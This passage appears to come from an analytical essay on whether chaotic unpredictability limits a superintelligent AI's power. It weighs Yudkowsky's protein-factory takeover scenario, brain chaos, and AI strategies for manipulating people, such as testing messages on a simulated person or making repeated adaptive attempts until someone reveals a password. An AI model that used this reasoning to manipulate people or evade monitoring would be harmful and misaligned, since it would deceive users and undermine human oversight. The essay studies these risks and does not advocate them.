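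A simple calculation shows how much an agent gains from being able to respond. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of working. If one failure ruins the plan, its chance of success is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If the agent can retry each step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The plan then succeeds 82% of the time, or 98% if the agent can make a third attempt at each step. The agent doesn't have to predict which steps will fail.

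Retrying works this well only if the agent notices each failure, the attempts are independent, and failures do no lasting harm. A secret plan against alert opponents may not meet these conditions. Suppose the agent can try each step as often as it likes, but each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the whole plan. The plan then has only a 34% chance of success, compared with 80% if each failure has a 10% chance of exposing it.

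Unpredictability can still protect people from an agent that can correct its mistakes, because the agent has to observe the results of its actions and act again. Both steps give people who are monitoring it opportunities to detect it.

### How large the advantage would be

An AI could still have a large advantage over people even if chaos limits some skills. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, however, argued in 2022 that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that for long-term goals no one can do better than rough rules of thumb. They concluded that humans using specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligent AI.

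Their evidence included data from Sweden in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. The data fit their theory, but AI Impacts offers another explanation. Leaders may also need charisma, and the most charismatic people don't always have the highest cognitive ability. The comparison also covers only the range of human ability, so it is weak evidence about minds far outside that range.

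AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence may help less where there is chaos, but thinks Barak and Edelman's conclusion is probably wrong. Finding good rules of thumb is difficult, and people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion depends on people already being close to the limit of the skills that matter most, which chaos alone can't establish. Someone who measures a chaotic system a million times more precisely can forecast it about 14 Lyapunov times further ahead. The extra time may be worthless to a farmer planning next year's crops but valuable to a trader who needs to act a few seconds before everyone else.

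Small advantages can also add up. A casino's 2.7% edge at European roulette earns it about $270 over 10,000 even-money bets of $1, give or take $100, so it has a better than 99% chance of making a profit. An AI that made slightly better decisions than its rivals could gain in the same way over many separate decisions, even if it often got individual ones wrong.

For controlling a chaotic system, reacting faster may help more than forecasting better. Measuring ten times more precisely lets a controller wait only about 2.3 Lyapunov times longer between corrections, but reacting ten times faster lets it control a system whose errors grow ten times faster. Computers already make such rapid corrections in fusion reactors. Faster computing helps less when the delay comes from something a computer cannot speed up, such as a ship crossing an ocean or a court reaching a decision.

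Another objection to the argument from chaos is that if unpredictable systems prevented a superintelligence from achieving much, they should have prevented humans from achieving much too. Humans gained far more power than other animals even though, for most of history, they could hardly forecast the weather. They still built roofs, stored grain and eventually put heating in their homes.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless. But Heninger and Johnson make the narrower claim that certain skills have ceilings, which is consistent with human success. The reply also doesn't show how much further anyone could go. People may already have found most of the useful regularities in the world, or only a small fraction of them. The critics point out that no principle favours the first possibility, and continued scientific progress counts against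 it.

AI Impacts itself gives three reasons the argument from chaos may be weaker than it first appears. Systems with many variables are hard to prove chaotic, engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant, and some chaotic systems can be controlled. It concludes that there are fewer truly unpredictable systems than chaotic ones.

People can also deliberately limit how well others can predict their actions. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die will, on average, win as often as they lose against any opponent who has to choose at the same time. A security guard who sets patrol times with a die gives an intruder no pattern to learn, but the intruder can still bribe the guard or watch until the patrol has passed.

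### Designing technology without experiments

Some scenarios in which an AI takes over depend on its ability to design new technology with little or no testing. In a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2022, an AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into microscopic factories, orders the proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The AI needs to know how molecules that nobody has made before will behave, but it doesn't need to predict distant events. If it had to run thousands of experiments first, the plan would take longer and people would be more likely to notice.

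Chaos by itself does not make experiments necessary. A chaotic machine follows a different path in each test, so testing doesn't remove uncertainty about the exact path it will follow next. Experiments can reveal unknown laws, the properties of a material, or a machine's average behaviour. A designer who already knew the laws and had enough computing power could often calculate the averages instead.

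Designers also tend to avoid chaos. A train on a track is easier to predict than a ball among bumpers, and AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent designer would prefer predictable parts because they make planning easier. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that even tiny programs can behave in very complicated ways, but engineers rarely see this because they choose programs whose behaviour they can foresee. An AI could do the same, but it would miss any useful designs whose behaviour is hard to foresee.

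Chaos is harder to avoid in fluids, because nobody can put every part of a fluid on a track. Engineers who design an aircraft wing need its average lift and drag, not the path of each eddy. But calculating these averages from the full equations takes a lot of computation. The smallest eddies become smaller as the Reynolds number rises, so the simulation needs more boxes and shorter time steps. By the standard estimate, the work grows as the cube of the Reynolds number, so a tenfold increase requires about a thousand times as much calculation. A wind tunnel can therefore be cheaper than a simulation, but a superintelligence with enough hardware might overcome this limit.

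Proteins show that a chaotic process can have a predictable result. A protein is a chain of molecular units that folds in water while water molecules constantly collide with it. Nobody can predict the exact path it takes as it folds, but many proteins end up in the same shape each time. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts many of these shapes accurately from the order of the units, without a new experiment for each protein. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades.

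The development of Covid-19 vaccines shows why testing is still needed. In January 2020, Moderna settled the genetic sequence for its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public. Trials, manufacturing and approval then took most of the year. The trials were necessary because scientists didn't know enough about the human body to calculate how well the vaccine would protect people or how often it would cause side effects. Both are averages over many people, so chaos did not make them unpredictable in principle.

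Amodei expects experiments to remain important for similar reasons. In his account, AI speeds up biology by doing biologists' work, including choosing and directing experiments, as well as by analysing existing data. He argues that more than half of biology's progress may come from about one major discovery a year, often a tool that lets scientists measure or change living things precisely. Such tools help scientists deal with complexity without having to predict every molecule.

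The case for experiments therefore depends much more on missing knowledge and computationally demanding calculations than on chaos. It is strongest for living things and new materials, and weakest for machines made of well-understood parts. An AI could reduce the number of tests by choosing them better, but nobody knows by how much. AlphaFold shows that enough earlier experiments can make new ones unnecessary for a particular question.

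### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson's most important example of a low ceiling is predicting a human being. The evidence for chaos is strongest in single nerve cells and small groups of cells. AI Impacts describes experiments on a thick squid nerve fibre, which can fire steadily, repeat a pattern or behave chaotically, depending on the voltage and the chemicals around it. Some of those conditions were very unnatural, but cells from sea slugs and lobsters have also shown signs of chaos. In one group of guinea pig neurons, a small difference doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

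Experiments with flashing lights show how a sense organ can become chaotic. When the light flashes fewer than 9 times per second, the retina of a salamander or a human responds to every flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes per second, it responds differently to every second flash. Above 12, the pattern repeats every four flashes, and above 15 the response becomes chaotic. Many simpler physical systems become chaotic through the same series of doublings in the length of the repeating pattern.

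The evidence for the whole brain is much less clear. Electrodes on the scalp record the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some studies of these recordings report chaos during normal activity, while others find that certain kinds of random noise would produce the same patterns. The clearest case is an epileptic seizure, in which small differences double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This seems to confuse the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor with the time a prediction stays accurate, which is usually several times longer. If errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and the copy starts with an error of one part in a million, it stays accurate for 6 to 10 seconds. If they double every 5 to 10 milliseconds, as in the guinea pig neurons, it stays accurate for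 only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Nobody knows which rate, if either, applies to a whole brain in normal use.

It is also unclear whether the motion of individual atoms affects what a person does. For that to happen, each level would have to amplify uncertainty from the one below, from atoms to proteins, neurons, networks and finally behaviour. AI Impacts finds that chaos is possible at nearly every level but says nobody has shown that the amplification continues through all of them. Noise in ion channels does change the timing of nerve signals, so molecular motion has some effect on neurons. But if neurons or networks average out these differences, someone predicting behaviour could ignore the molecules.

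A computer's behavior can be predicted without tracking its atoms, because each bit is designed to be a clear 0 or 1 and the jostling of atoms almost never affects the result. Heninger and Johnson think the brain may have no level at which such small motions can be ignored, and that this could make it extremely hard to simulate. Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain range from about 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second. The highest estimate is for a simulation that includes the random motion of molecules.

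Those figures matter less if the goal is to build something that thinks like a person instead of predicting one person's thoughts. A weather model's forecast for a day next month will be wrong, but it will still describe realistic weather. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon differ from the original and still think just as well. Heninger and Johnson reply that the brain's statistics may themselves change unpredictably, which would make even typical behaviour hard to imitate. They leave open whether this happens.

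They also suspect that chaos is useful to the brain, because evolution might otherwise have removed it. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis in which two researchers showed that chaotic activity could help a brain calculate probabilities, for example when it combines sight and sound to locate an object. If chaos helps by supplying varied, random-looking activity, a computer could probably use a random number generator instead. To show that computers are at a disadvantage, someone would have to find a mental ability for which this substitute doesn't work.

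### Predicting and manipulating a person

Some of a person's behaviour may be predictable even if their neurons are chaotic. It may be easy to forecast which train a commuter will catch tomorrow morning, for example, even if their exact brain activity is impossible to forecast. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and suggests that imagining ourselves in someone's position may predict their behaviour better than a detailed simulation of their neurons. It compares the simulation to a weather model, which it says does worse than historical averages beyond the Lyapunov time. The comparison understates what detailed models can do. Errors in large weather patterns grow 2.7-fold in about a day and a half, yet forecasts beat historical averages for about ten days.

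*A week in the life of the human brain* (Wang) reports direct evidence that brain activity can be both orderly and chaotic. Researchers recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 20 people for 3 to 12 days while they talked, slept and used phones or other devices. The brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what the people were doing. When behaviour changed, the networks moved chaotically between many configurations in short bursts. This suggests that people's behaviour may be easier to predict while they continue an activity than when they change to another.

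Heninger and Johnson argue that such unpredictability would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. It might simulate a person, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that works best. This method becomes unreliable if the simulation soon stops matching the person. AI Impacts adds that images or phrases designed to trigger an exact reaction may not work either, for the same reason.

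However, manipulating people doesn't usually require simulating them exactly. A fraudster who sends a million emails and fools one person in a thousand will find about 1,000 victims, give or take 32, without predicting who they will be. Someone with a single target can watch how that person responds and change the approach. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 92% of the time. A real target might grow suspicious after the first few attempts, but a good manipulator would also learn from them.

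Persuading someone to open a door requires much less than complete control of their brain. AI Impacts argues that complete control would require corrections more than once a second, some of them at precise places inside the brain, and this may be right. The brain can also respond to an outside signal in an orderly way. In rabbits, neurons that process smells normally fire chaotically. When a rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise, the firing settles into a repeating pattern specific to that smell, without any correction of individual atoms.

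The most important premise is therefore that successful manipulation depends on detailed prediction of an individual. AI Impacts offers little evidence for this premise. It suggested checking how well the most skilled human brainwashers can control people, but had not done so. Ordinary advertising and fraud already work without detailed prediction, although their success doesn't show how much more persuasive an AI could become.

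Chaos protects people better against manipulation that must take effect after a long delay than against manipulation that works quickly. A manipulator cannot count on a single remark today to produce a specific action next month, especially if the person talks to other people in between. Keeping someone on a chosen course may require continued contact, so cutting off that contact could weaken the influence. But cutting it off won't help if the manipulator needed only a single act, such as revealing a password or transferring money, and the person has already done it.
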